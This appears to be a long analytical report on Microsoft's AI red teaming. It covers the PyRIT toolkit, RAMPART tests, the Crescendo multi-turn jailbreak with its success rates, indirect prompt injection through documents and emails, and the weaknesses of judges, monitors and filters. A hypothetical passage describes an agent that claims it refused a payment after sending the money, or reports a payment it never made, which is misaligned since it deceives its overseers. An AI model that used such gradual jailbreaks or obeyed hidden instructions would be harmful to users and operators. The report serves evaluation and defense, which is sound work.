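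Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much such results can tell us. Suppose that a model gives harmful answers to either 1% or 0.5% of a certain kind of prompt, and that a tester wants to know which. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no harmful answers to n independent prompts is (1 − p)^n. A clean result therefore multiplies the odds that the model has the higher rate by

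[(1 − 0.01) / (1 − 0.005)]^n.

With 520 prompts, the size of the public benchmark AdvBench, this factor is about 0.07, which is good evidence for the lower rate. But if the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the factor is 0.77, and the clean result is very weak evidence. For harms rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000 prompts, even a clean run of 100,000 prompts would not halve the odds of the higher rate. Benchmarks can give useful assurance about common failures but not about very rare ones, which may include the most catastrophic.

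A skilled red team can learn more from fewer attempts, provided it succeeds much more often against unsafe systems than safe ones. Kaur describes a campaign that would break 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. One failure of this campaign is as informative as about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts at the 0.1% rate. The result of a campaign that would break 90% of both kinds of system would not help distinguish them.

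This makes it hard to judge Microsoft's products from the review. Its authors believe that every system is vulnerable, so breaking one product does not show that it is worse than another. To compare products, readers would need to know how often the team failed and how hard it tried. But a reproduced attack does prove that a product can fail in a particular way, which was reason enough to fix the video tool.

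Publishing attack success rates would not automatically solve this. Chouldechova and colleagues, who all work at Microsoft, most of them at Microsoft Research, argue that many comparisons of such rates are unsound. They say a comparison is meaningful only if the rates estimate quantities worth comparing and the tests measure those quantities accurately. For example, two teams might both report an "attack success rate" but measure different things, because one allows a single attempt per harmful request while the other makes many attempts and counts the best.

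*What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reviews 76 red-teaming papers and finds that many take their criteria for success from earlier datasets or judging prompts without stating them. It also compares eight evaluators on identical model outputs. The choice of evaluator and cutoff changed the measured success rate and, in one comparison, which of two models looked more robust. The experiment used only two open-weight models and one set of English prompts, so the effect could be larger or smaller elsewhere.

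Microsoft's red team could avoid most of these difficulties by publishing simpler figures, such as how many operations led to a fix before release, how many flaws remained open at launch and how often a retest succeeded. These figures would not require a universal definition of harm and would reveal little of use to attackers.

### Is red teaming "security theater"?

A year before the review, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) asked in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* whether red teaming was becoming "security theater", a display of security that reassures people without protecting them. They examined six exercises, including Microsoft's testing of Bing Chat, and surveyed 104 research papers. They found no agreement on what red teaming is, who should do it or how to judge its success. The organizers of only three of the exercises had published specific examples of harmful behavior. There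 were no standards for reporting fixes, so outsiders often could not tell whether developers had dealt with what the testers found.

All six exercises found problems, but none led to a decision not to release the model. Six cases are few, and developers may have fixed the worst problems in time. A company that cancels a model might also never publicize the tests. But Feffer and colleagues also point to a conflict of interest. An internal team may never recommend blocking its employer's product, while outsiders who might recommend it usually lack the power to block anything. The researchers still consider red teaming useful, because in every case it revealed harmful behavior that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, but they object to treating it as an answer to every concern about AI.

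In the later paper *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta argue that companies test models too narrowly and too late. They say a red team should question a project from the start, including whether it needs AI at all. They also call red teaming "merely a performative exercise" unless an organization tracks the findings, fixes them and checks the fixes. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) presents red teaming as part of a broader pattern in which AI companies acknowledge concerns and point to measures already underway. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) argues for public testing by third parties and says that AI red teaming "lacks a coherent theoretical foundation".

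Some of the criticism comes from within Microsoft. In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, four Microsoft Research staff (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) compare red teaming with the early years of social media content moderation, when platforms relied on their own engineers to decide what was harmful. Those engineers often underestimated harms to groups unlike themselves, and red teamers could repeat the mistake. Nondisclosure agreements may also prevent employees from raising concerns publicly, and reading disturbing output all day can harm red teamers. Gillespie and colleagues used no internal information about Microsoft, so their essay raises questions about the company's red team but doesn't show that it has these problems.

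Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge "a healthy dose of skepticism" about red teaming in their introduction and offer their experience as a partial reply. They answer the charge of vagueness fairly well. Their threat model requires a tester to state who the attacker is, what the weakness is and what harm follows, and the case studies show it in use. They also agree about testing whole systems with Majumdar and colleagues, who cite the Microsoft review when they complain that others focus too much on models. The Microsoft team leaves open how far to standardize red teaming across companies.

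The review is a weaker answer to the charge that red teaming is for show. Dividing the work between the red team and the groups that measure and fix what it finds may work well inside Microsoft, but outsiders mostly see the red team's part. Bullwinkel and colleagues do not describe a case in which a finding delayed or stopped a release. The video case shows that at least one finding led to a repair, but we can't tell from it how often that happens.

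### Help from outside the company

When Microsoft announced the External Red Team Alliance in July 2026, it wrote that outside expertise is "no longer supplemental to red teaming" and in many cases essential. Its gifts to the 18 university labs come with no required results. Some of the labs study how attackers could manipulate or abuse AI systems, and others study how AI could help defenders. The alliance's specialist network is closer to the red team's daily work because its members can take part in tests directly.

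At least two of the gifts were small, at $25,000 each. One went to a University of Washington lab that studies social and technical aspects of safety, according to *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative* (Pistorius, 2026). Another went to NYU's Alignment Research Group, which works on the longer-term risks of highly capable language models (NYU, 2026). If all 18 labs received the same amount, the total would be $450,000.

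The lack of conditions helps protect the labs' independence, though a lab that hopes for another gift may still hesitate to embarrass the donor. It also means the labs don't have to test Microsoft's products, so the alliance could improve the field's methods without providing the independent check on Microsoft that the critics want. The specialists can examine the products, but they are less independent because they do so as participants in Microsoft's own tests.

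Microsoft's agreements with two governments come closer to an independent check. In May 2026 Microsoft announced that it would work with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, and the UK's AI Security Institute. The US agreement lets CAISI evaluate models before deployment. Google and xAI made similar commitments at a time when officials were alarmed by the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026).

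The agreements also cover research on testing methods. Microsoft says in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* that it will develop shared datasets and more reproducible procedures with the American scientists, partly building on the red team's tools for detecting compromised models. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, called for "independent, rigorous measurement science" in ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*. The British institute will work with Microsoft on evaluating dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them. It will also study how conversational AI treats users in sensitive situations, which could help with the kind of judgment that individual testers had to make in the distressed-user case.

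Government testers do not depend on Microsoft for their salaries and have national security expertise that the company lacks. However, the agreements focus on Microsoft's most advanced models and on large-scale dangers, while three-quarters of the products in the red team's review were apps, plugins and copilots. An outdated video library could easily fall outside the agreements' scope. Microsoft has promised to share what it learns, but its announcement does not commit either institute to publishing results or give either one the power to block a release.

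## PyRIT and the automation of red teaming

PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Toolkit, lets each tester on Microsoft's AI Red Team try more attacks. It began in 2022 as a set of one-off scripts for testing generative AI, and the team released it as open-source software in February 2024. By then Microsoft had found that its earlier toolkit, Counterfit, did not meet its needs for generative products.

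### Why manual testing is slow

Suppose a team wants to test a chatbot for eight kinds of harm. It writes 50 requests for each kind, disguises every request in ten ways and sends each version 20 times. That makes 80,000 replies. If it takes 30 seconds to send a message and read the answer, one person would need about four months of full-time work. Testing images and speech as well would take longer.

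Testers repeat attacks because one that fails once may succeed on a later try. In its announcement of PyRIT, Microsoft pointed out that the software around the model can also cause this variation by calling different plugins, and that a small change in wording can change the result. A tester has to send the same input about 300 times to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs on 1% of tries.

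Repeating a request can even make a jailbreak unnecessary. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from an earlier jailbreak study and sent them unaltered to Llama 2 7B Chat, a small model from Meta. They collected 50 replies to each request, at a setting that made the model's answers very random. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. The earlier study had reported 31% for a single try and 88% for the best of its 17 jailbreaks. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not exactly comparable, and users of a commercial chatbot usually can't change its randomness. But a test that sends each request once could badly underestimate how often a persistent attacker would succeed.

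### One test from start to finish

*PyRIT*, a paper by Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues for a 2024 conference on machine learning for security, describes six parts that testers can combine. For example, a tester could use them together to try to get a bank's assistant to talk like a pirate, a harmless goal that its system prompt forbids.

The tester first chooses a target, which is whatever PyRIT sends messages to (here, the bank's assistant). The tester then chooses a dataset, which supplies the requests. It can hold finished prompts, or templates with a gap for the request so that one template can be used for many goals. The first release included jailbreak templates that were already public.

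Converters then change the request before PyRIT sends it. One might translate it into Welsh, and another might turn the Welsh text into an image. Testers can stack converters to turn a short list of requests into thousands of attempts. Some converters only swap letters, while others use a language model to rephrase the request or change its tone.

A scorer checks the assistant's reply. For this goal, it would return true if the assistant talked like a pirate and false otherwise. Other scorers grade a reply on a scale or sort it into categories. The memory stores each request before and after conversion, along with the reply and the score. Without the original English, a tester reading the records later might not know what an image of Welsh text was meant to achieve.

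The sixth part runs the attack by connecting the other five. In a single-turn attack, PyRIT sends a message and scores the reply. In a multi-turn attack, another language model plays the attacker. If the assistant answers in formal English, the attacking model uses that reply to write a new message, such as a request for help with a children's play about the sea. The exchange continues until the scorer returns true or the conversation reaches its limit. PyRIT automates many published attacks, including Crescendo, a multi-turn jailbreak from Microsoft.

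A PyRIT target can be a storage account as well as a model. To test indirect prompt injection, PyRIT can upload a document with a hidden instruction to the account and then ask an assistant to summarize it. If the instruction is to talk like a pirate and the attack works, the assistant will do so even though the user asked only for a summary.

The 2024 paper and Microsoft's documentation from January 2025 call the part of PyRIT that runs an attack an "orchestrator". Microsoft's current documentation calls it an "attack". PyRIT's memory used to run on the database programs DuckDB and Azure Tables, and now runs on SQLite or Azure SQL. Version 1.0.0 came out in July 2026, according to *PyRIT*, an assessment of the tool by the consultancy Rubinlake. Microsoft's package page for version 1.2.1, *PyRIT*, lists a command-line scanner and CoPyRIT, a graphical interface for people who want to conduct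 the conversations themselves.

### Letting a model judge the replies

Sending 80,000 messages is of little use if somebody has to read every answer. Song (2026) recalls in *Scoring Scorers* that PyRIT at first scored answers by searching for text. If the goal was to extract a password, the program looked for the password. If it found the word "Sorry", it counted the reply as a refusal. This works when success has a fixed form, but no list of words identifies every harmful answer.

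The team therefore had language models judge the replies against written criteria. The judges sometimes flagged answers that were off topic, or that sounded dangerous but were harmless. They also missed harmful content when polite words and disclaimers surrounded it.

The judge's errors can greatly affect the measured attack success rate. Suppose a team sends 1,000 attacks to a product and 100 succeed. The judge catches 90% of the successes but wrongly counts 10% of the failures as successes. The developers then fix the product so that only 20 attacks in 1,000 succeed, and the team repeats the test.

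| | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that really succeed | 100 | 20 |
| Real successes that the judge catches | 90 | 18 |
| Real successes that the judge misses | 10 | 2 |
| Failures that the judge counts as successes | 90 | 98 |
| True success rate | 10% | 2% |
| Measured success rate | 18% | 11.6% |

The fix removed 80% of the successful attacks, but the measured success rate fell by only about a third, because false positives matter most when real successes are rare. A perfectly safe product would still score 10%. If a product really failed 60% of the time, the measured rate with the same judge would be 58%, since there would be slightly more missed successes than false positives.

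If *a* is the true success rate, *c* the share of successes the judge catches and *f* the share of failures it wrongly counts, then on average

measured rate = *c* × *a* + *f* × (1 − *a*).

A team that knows *c* and *f* can work backwards to the true rate:

*a* = (measured rate − *f*) / (*c* − *f*).

With the numbers after the fix, this gives (0.116 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1), or 2%. But *c* and *f* depend on what the judge is reading. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that each fail half the time. A judge that is 80% accurate on both could report a 46% failure rate for one and 60% for the other, because it makes different kinds of error on each. They also cite a study in which the judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviors for a harmful one, an error that was rare with other models. A comparison between Claude and another model would then have reflected the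 judges' errors as well as the models' safety.

To measure how accurate its judges were, Microsoft's team spent months collecting several hundred prompts and replies and having people from the AI Red Team and expert vendors grade them. PyRIT now stores a judge's results under a fingerprint of its settings, including the model and the scoring instructions, so the old accuracy figures cannot be applied to a judge whose settings have changed.

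Microsoft's *Scorer Metrics* reports how well ten judges determined whether an attack met its goal. The judge with the best overall balance caught 96% of the real successes, but only 76% of the replies it flagged were real successes. With the reported accuracy of 83%, these figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 28% of the failed attacks. This judge runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o and checks only whether the model refused, counting every other reply as a success. That probably explains many of its false positives, since a model can fail to refuse and still say nothing useful.

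Another GPT-4o judge checked directly whether the reply met the goal. It wrongly counted about 8% of the failures as successes and missed 30% of the real successes. If each judge kept its error rates on a product with a true success rate of 10%, the measured rate would be about 35% with the first judge and about 15% with the second. Newer models may well be better judges, but a success rate from an automated test means little unless the tester also states how often the judge is wrong.

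Judging how serious a reply is can be even harder. On a scale from 0 to 1, a GPT-4o judge's scores differed from those of human graders by an average of 0.16 for violence and 0.34 for a category called "exploits", where the agreement was weak by Microsoft's standard.

Long conversations make the problem worse because a multi-turn attack ends as soon as the judge returns true. If a judge wrongly flags 10% of harmless replies and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in ten harmless replies is 65%. A person can catch these errors by reading the flagged conversations. Missed successes are more dangerous because few testers will read thousands of conversations that the judge marked as failures.

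A badly chosen dataset can also make results misleading, even with a perfect judge. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities from the study that had tested 17 jailbreaks. They found that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's rules, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. A model that answered most of them could get a high attack success rate without doing much wrong.

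### Evidence that it saves time

Microsoft's best-known claim for PyRIT, made in the 2024 announcement, is that in an exercise on one of its Copilot products, the red team picked a harm category, generated several thousand malicious prompts and scored the replies "in the matter of hours instead of weeks".

The claim is plausible, since software can send thousands of messages faster than a person can. But Microsoft did not report how many failures the exercise found, how many of them a person confirmed or how accurate the scoring was. It also did not compare the exercise with a manual test of the same product. A skilled tester working by hand would send fewer prompts, learn from each reply and perhaps find the same flaw in an afternoon. The exercise supports only the claim that automation saves time when sending and scoring a large batch of prompts, and the same limit applies to the 160 hours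 of probing that the team reported saving elsewhere.

Lopez Munoz and colleagues also tested PyRIT on Gandalf, a public game from the security company Lakera in which players try to make a chatbot reveal a password. The game has ten levels with increasingly strong defenses. With GPT-4o as the attacker, PyRIT extracted the passwords for levels 1 to 4, which showed that the multi-turn attack works without a person writing each message. Gandalf was an easy test because it does not remember earlier messages, so it could not detect repeated probing, and because a password is easier to check than most harmful content.

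The red team has used PyRIT a lot. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, the toolkit helped the team move from fully manual probing to work supported by automation. The exact number of operations is less clear. The 2024 paper reports more than 100 with PyRIT, but the team's later review lists only a little over 80 in total, covering more than 100 products, so the earlier figure probably refers to products.

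Other people use PyRIT too. In July 2024 the project had about 1,500 stars, which are users' bookmarks, on the code-sharing site GitHub. Rubinlake reports about 4,500 stars in autumn 2026 and about 80,000 downloads in the 30 days to September 30. Many of those downloads probably came from automated systems that reinstall the software for every test, so the number of users must be much smaller. More than a hundred people outside Microsoft have contributed code, and a partnership with Stanford added several attacks from academic papers. These figures don't show how many flaws PyRIT has found. A fair trial could give two groups of testers the same product and the same number of hours, let only one group use PyRIT, and count the distinct failures each group confirmed.

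Using PyRIT well also takes skill. The 2026 paper *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, which presents a competing tool from the security company Dreadnode, argues that testers need to know which attacks and converters to combine, though Dreadnode has a commercial reason to call PyRIT difficult. Dreadnode's alternative is an agent that takes a goal in plain language and sets up the test itself. The paper promises the same reduction in time that Microsoft did, "From Weeks to Hours".

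### The AI Red Teaming Agent

Microsoft has also built PyRIT into a product for customers who don't have a red team. In April 2025, Microsoft released a preview of the AI Red Teaming Agent in Azure AI Foundry (now Microsoft Foundry), its platform for building AI applications. The service attacks a customer's model or application automatically, calculates attack success rates and produces a scorecard to help the customer decide whether the system is ready to deploy.

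In November 2025, Microsoft extended the preview to agents, with four kinds of test:

- For data leakage, the service gives the agent simulated tools containing made-up sensitive data and tries to get the data out.
- For prohibited actions, it tries to make the agent do things that the customer's policy forbids or reserves for human approval, such as changing a password. A person has to confirm the list of forbidden actions before the test starts.
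- For task adherence, it checks whether the agent reached its goal, obeyed its rules and followed the correct procedure.
- For indirect prompt injection, it hides attacks in the emails or documents that simulated tools return, and checks whether the agent carries them out.

Simulated tools make these tests safe because a successful attack cannot leak a real customer's records. But the tests would miss flaws in the real tools, such as an outdated component like the FFmpeg version in the red team's video case.

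The leak test can also produce false positives because it flags text in the format of sensitive data, whether the data is real or invented. An agent that makes up a bank account number therefore fails the test without having leaked anything. That may be a reasonable precaution, but a customer who reads only the scorecard could think an agent is leaking data when it is making data up. In a testimonial in Microsoft's announcement, the software company Blue Yonder says the service helps it find risks before they become costly incidents, but it gives no figures.

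### What PyRIT cannot see an agent do

In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, and OWASP's AI Exchange published an outside assessment of the toolkit, *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming*. It rates PyRIT highly for sending attacks, holding multi-turn conversations, scoring replies and keeping records. Its main criticism is that PyRIT evaluates agents by what they write.

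Suppose a tester tells a finance agent to make a payment it should refuse. PyRIT can score the agent's reply, but on its own it cannot check whether the agent called the payment system. The agent might refuse in words after sending the money, or report a payment it never made. PyRIT also does not track an agent's internal state, such as a false memory an attacker planted. It has no built-in way to detect drift in an agent's behavior over a long task, and it cannot test several agents working together.

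The assessment estimates PyRIT's coverage at 95% or more for core red teaming, 80% for testing an agent's responses to prompts and 40% for validating the whole agent system. These percentages look like rough judgments. For example, the assessment's table shows full support for all five core capabilities, which would mean 100% coverage.

The Alliance also finds the toolkit hard for beginners to use. They have to choose the goals, connect the agent and find suitable models to serve as attacker and judge. Many commercial models refuse to write attacks, so testers spend time looking for one that will.

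Parts of the assessment seem to describe an older version of PyRIT. It still refers to orchestrators and DuckDB, and it describes PyRIT's built-in connections as mostly limited to OpenAI, Azure and generic web addresses. In May 2026, the project's home page, Microsoft's *PyRIT*, already listed Anthropic, Google and browser-based applications. The criticism about agents does not depend on these details, and Microsoft had started to address it a month before the assessment came out.

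### RAMPART and tests that run on every change

A red team's report describes a product as it was when it was tested. If developers later change the system prompt, add a tool or switch models, an old flaw could return. In May 2026, Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* announced two open-source tools for people who build agents. RAMPART, which builds on PyRIT, turns red team findings and past incidents into tests that developers can run repeatedly.

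Most software companies already use continuous integration, a system that runs tests whenever a programmer submits a change and can block the change if a test fails. RAMPART tests run the same way and use pytest, a common testing tool for Python.

RAMPART can, for example, test an email assistant that a red team has tricked into forwarding a contract. An engineer first writes an adapter, a short piece of code that connects RAMPART to the assistant. The test then places an email with a hidden instruction in a mailbox, asks the assistant for a summary and checks whether it called its function for sending mail. The test is for unauthorized messages, so the summary's accuracy doesn't matter.

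Because the assistant's behavior varies, RAMPART can run the test many times and require a minimum share of safe runs, which is 80% in Microsoft's example. For a serious attack, that would be a low standard. If an agent obeyed a hidden instruction in 20% of runs, an attacker who sent ten such emails would have an 89% chance of succeeding at least once, assuming independent tries. With only ten runs, an agent that is safe just 70% of the time would also meet the 80% threshold about 38% of the time. Each team sets its own threshold, and a team with a deadline has an incentive to set it low.

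Microsoft's incident responders have used RAMPART on a real vulnerability, Siva Kumar said in Help Net Security's *Microsoft open-sources tools for designing and testing AI agents*. They generated 100 variants of the reported attack, tested how well each one worked, applied fixes and ran the variants again. Siva Kumar said this took hours instead of the weeks experts would have needed, but did not say how many variants worked before and after the fixes. Those figures would have been a better measure of the tool's value than the time saved. Testing variants is still sensible, because when Microsoft first tried to stop the Word worm described earlier, Måløy got around the mitigation within a week.

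RAMPART answers the Cloud Security Alliance's main criticism fairly well, because it inspects which tools an agent calls and what side effects follow. The test of the finance agent could fail because money moved, regardless of what the agent wrote. The Foundry service also examines tool calls, but it uses simulated tools, while a RAMPART adapter connects to the agent the developers are building.

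The other gaps mostly remain. RAMPART's most mature tests cover indirect prompt injection, and Microsoft announced no specific support for groups of agents or for drift over long tasks. A developer who thinks of testing for a planted memory could write that test if the adapter gives access to the agent's memory. Writing adapters and datasets also takes work, though of a kind software engineers are used to. Hatem Ayad, a Microsoft veteran and chief technology officer of Clarvos, told IT Brew that users have to be close to Microsoft's ecosystem. That may be true in practice, but the code is open and an adapter can in principle connect any agent.

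RAMPART is also better at keeping known flaws fixed than at finding new ones. Microsoft describes PyRIT as the tool for security researchers looking for flaws in a finished system and RAMPART as the one for engineers still building it. A product could pass every RAMPART test and still fail against an attack that nobody has documented yet.

### Clarity and design review

Clarity, the second tool in the May 2026 release, is meant to catch design mistakes before anyone writes code, because some flaws are expensive to fix by the time anyone can test for them. Microsoft says the costliest safety failures it sees almost always go back to an early design mistake, such as giving an agent a tool without working out what could go wrong.

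It asks a team about the problem it wants to solve, the possible solutions and how each could fail. Several AI reviewers examine the design separately, for example from the point of view of an attacker or a user who makes mistakes. The team then groups the possible failures, traces their causes and decides how to handle them. For the email assistant, a useful question would be whether it needs to send mail.

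Clarity saves the answers as text files next to the product's code. If the team later changes its description of the problem, Clarity flags the parts of the analysis that may be out of date. The files record which alternatives the team rejected and why, so a red team working months later can see whether anyone considered a risk it finds. Microsoft's engineers used Clarity before its release, but the company has not reported how often the tool changed a design. Clarity's AI reviewers may all miss the same problems, particularly if they run on the same model.

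## The Crescendo multi-turn jailbreak

Crescendo, one of the attacks PyRIT automates, is a jailbreak from Microsoft that spreads a forbidden request over several ordinary-looking messages. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan described it in *Great, Now Write an Article About That* in April 2024, and Russinovich and colleagues presented the paper at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025.

Most jailbreaks known at the time fit in a single message. Some used computer-generated strings of text, and others told the model to play a character without rules. Once a company knows about such a message, it can often train a filter to recognize it. Crescendo is harder to block this way because its messages are polite, readable and different each time.

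### Why gradual requests work

A Crescendo conversation starts with a general question related to the attacker's goal. Each later message asks for a little more and refers back to what the model has just written. The attacker rarely has to name the goal, because the model's replies already contain most of the material. Russinovich and colleagues compare this to the "foot in the door" effect in psychology, in which people who have agreed to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one.

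Microsoft's researchers tested the idea on Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, with the fairly harmless goal of getting it to write a paragraph containing a swear word. The conversation took three messages. To estimate how likely the model was to comply, they measured the probability that its reply would begin with "Sure" rather than "I", as in "I cannot".

The model was almost certain to comply with the second message if it had already answered the first, but the probability that it would comply was only 36.2% without the first. For the third message, the probability was 99.9% after the full conversation and 17.3% if the first message was missing. When the researchers reworded the third message to name the swear word instead of referring to the model's reply, the probability fell below 1%, although the request was the same.

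No single sentence seemed to be responsible. When the researchers fed the model's previous reply back to it one sentence at a time, each sentence generally made compliance more likely, except one that reminded the model that the word was controversial. The probability of compliance still reached 100% after they removed the most influential sentence. The exact percentages matter less than the large differences between them, because this was one conversation with one model and a reply that begins with "Sure" can still be useless.

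### The 2024 results

Russinovich and colleagues first tried Crescendo by hand on seven models: GPT-4, two versions each of Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, and Llama 2 and 3. They chose ten tasks and allowed up to four attempts at each. Crescendo succeeded in 69 of the 70 combinations of model and task. In two of the successful cases, a filter in Google's chat service blocked the finished output, and the researchers confirmed the success on a version without the filter.

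The tasks varied a lot in seriousness. They included a drug recipe and an extremist manifesto, but also a profanity-filled rant about inflation and a story in which one man cuts another with a knife. Many people would not mind a model writing the last two.

The researchers also built Crescendomation, which automates the attack and is now part of PyRIT. They used GPT-4 as the attacker. If the target refuses, the program removes the refused message from the conversation and tries a different one, up to ten times.

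GPT-4 also judged the results, but it sometimes agreed that a reply had completed the task and still called it a failure because the reply broke safety rules. The researchers added a second GPT-4 judge to check the first one's reasoning and overturn such verdicts. They also read the highest-scoring replies themselves and ran the output through moderation services from Google and Microsoft, neither of which covered misinformation. Reading the best replies can confirm that an attack worked at least once, but it does little to check the average success rate.

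In the main comparison, the researchers tested Crescendo and four earlier attacks on 50 harmful requests from AdvBench. Many-shot jailbreaking fills the model's input with examples of harmful answers. PAIR has a second model rewrite a prompt repeatedly. The Contextual Interaction Attack plans a series of questions in advance, and Chain of Attack steers a conversation toward the goal. The table gives the average success rate and, in brackets, the share of requests on which an attack succeeded at least once.

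| Attack | GPT-4 | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 22.0% (22%) | 24.0% (24%) |
| Contextual Interaction Attack | 35.6% (82%) | 42.4% (92%) |
| Many-shot jailbreaking | 37.0% (86%) | 35.4% (88%) |
| PAIR | 40.0% (76%) | 33.0% (80%) |
| Crescendo | 56.2% (98%) | 82.6% (100%) |

The paper's abstract reports that Crescendo did 29–61% better than the other attacks on GPT-4 and 49–71% better on Gemini Pro. These figures match the table only if one divides the gap between two attacks by Crescendo's own success rate. For example, Crescendo's success rate on GPT-4 was 56.2%, which beat PAIR by 16.2 percentage points, and 16.2 is 29% of 56.2. In percentage points, the margins were about 16–34 on GPT-4 and 40–59 on Gemini Pro. Dividing by the older attack's rate, which is more usual, would give improvements of 41–155% on GPT-4 and 95–244% on Gemini Pro.

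The highest figure in each range comes from Chain of Attack, which the researchers ran with its default settings instead of running it ten separate times, as they did with the other attacks. Without it, the ranges would shrink to 29–37% and 49–60%. Crescendo's lead is also smaller when an attacker can try repeatedly. Many-shot jailbreaking succeeded at least once on 43 of the 50 requests to GPT-4, compared with 49 for Crescendo.

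On 100 requests from another benchmark, HarmBench, Crescendo had an average success rate of 63.2% against GPT-4, compared with 38.9% for many-shot jailbreaking. The automated attack failed every time on nine of the requests, but the researchers succeeded on all nine by hand.

*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) provides some independent support for the ranking. It compared five multi-turn attacks under the same limits, with at most ten exchanges, and counted a success only if three different judges agreed. Crescendo came first on three of the four models, and the later attack X-Teaming beat it on GPT-5. The stricter conditions reduced Chain of Attack's success rate on GPT-4o from 92.5%, measured with its own judge and a large budget, to 44.7%, while Crescendo's fell only from 74.2% to 67.3%.

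### Filters that read the whole conversation

A filter that reads one message at a time gets little evidence of a Crescendo attack. The last message might only ask for a change to the previous reply, which the filter has not read. Microsoft explained in April 2024 that no single message was a threat by itself and that looking for keywords was not enough. The target model was also poor at detecting the attack, since each request followed naturally from something it had already written.

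Russinovich and colleagues tested two defenses against Crescendo that wrap every user message in instructions to behave ethically. Both made the attack less successful on some of the harder tasks but made little difference on others, such as political misinformation. Allowing more turns and retries partly restored the attack's success.

Microsoft told OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic about Crescendo before publication, and one organization worked with the researchers to improve its filters. Microsoft also updated its Copilot assistants and announced two defenses. One was a multi-turn filter, which examines the conversation so far as well as the newest message. Microsoft said that giving this longer text to its existing detectors, without improving them, "significantly reduced the efficacy of Crescendo".

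The other defense, AI Watchdog, is a separate AI system trained on examples of attacks. According to SC Magazine, it checks both the main model's input and its output. The separation is meant to keep instructions that influence the main model from also influencing the monitor. This probably helps, though the same wording may still work on both.

Microsoft did not publish Crescendo's success rate before and after the multi-turn filter, or any measured effect for AI Watchdog, so "significantly" could mean anything from a modest improvement to a nearly complete fix. It also did not say how often the new filter blocked innocent conversations. In the same post, Microsoft did give before-and-after figures for Spotlighting, its defense against instructions hidden in documents.

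Two of Crescendo's inventors, Russinovich and Salem, later sounded less confident about defenses. In July 2025, they wrote in *Crescendo* that they knew of no defense against multi-turn jailbreaks except output filters, though they may not have been counting partial defenses. Output filters have an advantage because the harmful text eventually has to appear in a reply, however innocent the questions were. But the filters have trouble recognizing misinformation, which can look like any other article, and an attacker can disguise words by swapping characters.

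A more recent paper, *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta and Masoudi, 2026), suggests that giving a detector more text does not always help. Sheta and Masoudi used PyRIT to run Crescendo against Llama 3.1 8B and collected 149 successful attacks, averaging about three user messages each. They mixed these with 2,000 real chatbot conversations and tested GradSafe, a detector that compares a prompt's effect on the model's gradients with a pattern typical of harmful prompts.

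They scored the detector by how often it rated a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary conversation. Guessing would give 50%. GradSafe also scored 50% when it read one user message at a time, but only 32% when it read them all together. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, scored 14%, rising to 19% when it read all the user messages. The ordinary conversations looked more dangerous than the attacks, probably because real users can be emotional or ask about sensitive subjects, while Crescendo's messages are calm and formal.

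This result does not refute Microsoft's claim. Sheta and Masoudi hid the model's replies from both detectors to test whether a filter could stop an attack before the model answered, while Microsoft's filter looks at "the entire pattern of the prior conversation", which presumably includes the replies. Still, the result makes it risky to assume that an existing detector will improve just because it is given a longer input.

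False alarms are another difficulty. On multi-turn jailbreaks written by people, which were easier to detect than Crescendo, GradSafe at its best caught 51% of attacks and wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary conversations. If a service handled a million conversations and one in a thousand was an attack, GradSafe would catch about 510 attacks and raise about 99,900 false alarms. Only about one in 200 flagged conversations would be an attack, so a company could not reasonably block every conversation it flagged.

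Detectors designed for conversations may do better. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) presents one that processes each message separately before judging the whole conversation. The detector outperformed a range of alternatives, including Claude Opus 4.7, on conversations unlike those it was trained on. The paper leaves for future work attackers who adapt to the detector. This gap matters because a Crescendo attacker already changes course after every refusal.

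### Inside the model

Members of the AI Red Team and two of Crescendo's inventors examined a target model's internal computations to look for why the attack works. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich et al., 2025) compares two versions of Llama-3-8B, one with ordinary safety training and one that also had circuit breakers. This defense retrains a model so that its internal processing is disrupted when it starts to produce harmful text, which often turns the output into nonsense.

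The inventors of circuit breakers had used them to reduce the average success rate of single-message jailbreaks to 3.8%. But when the Microsoft team used PyRIT to run Crescendo with ten harmful goals, the attack succeeded 64.2% of the time against the ordinary model and 54.2% against the one with circuit breakers. The effect of the defense varied widely by goal. The success rate fell from 55.6% to 7.1% for instructions on making a simple incendiary weapon, but rose from 52.9% to 62.5% for instructions on converting a firearm.

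With so few attempts, some of these differences could be due to chance. The team planned 20 attempts per goal, but a rate of 7.1% is impossible with 20 attempts and fits one success in 14, so some runs apparently did not count. The automated judges' ratings also did not always match the team's definition of success, so the researchers carried out five successful attacks by hand for the detailed analysis.

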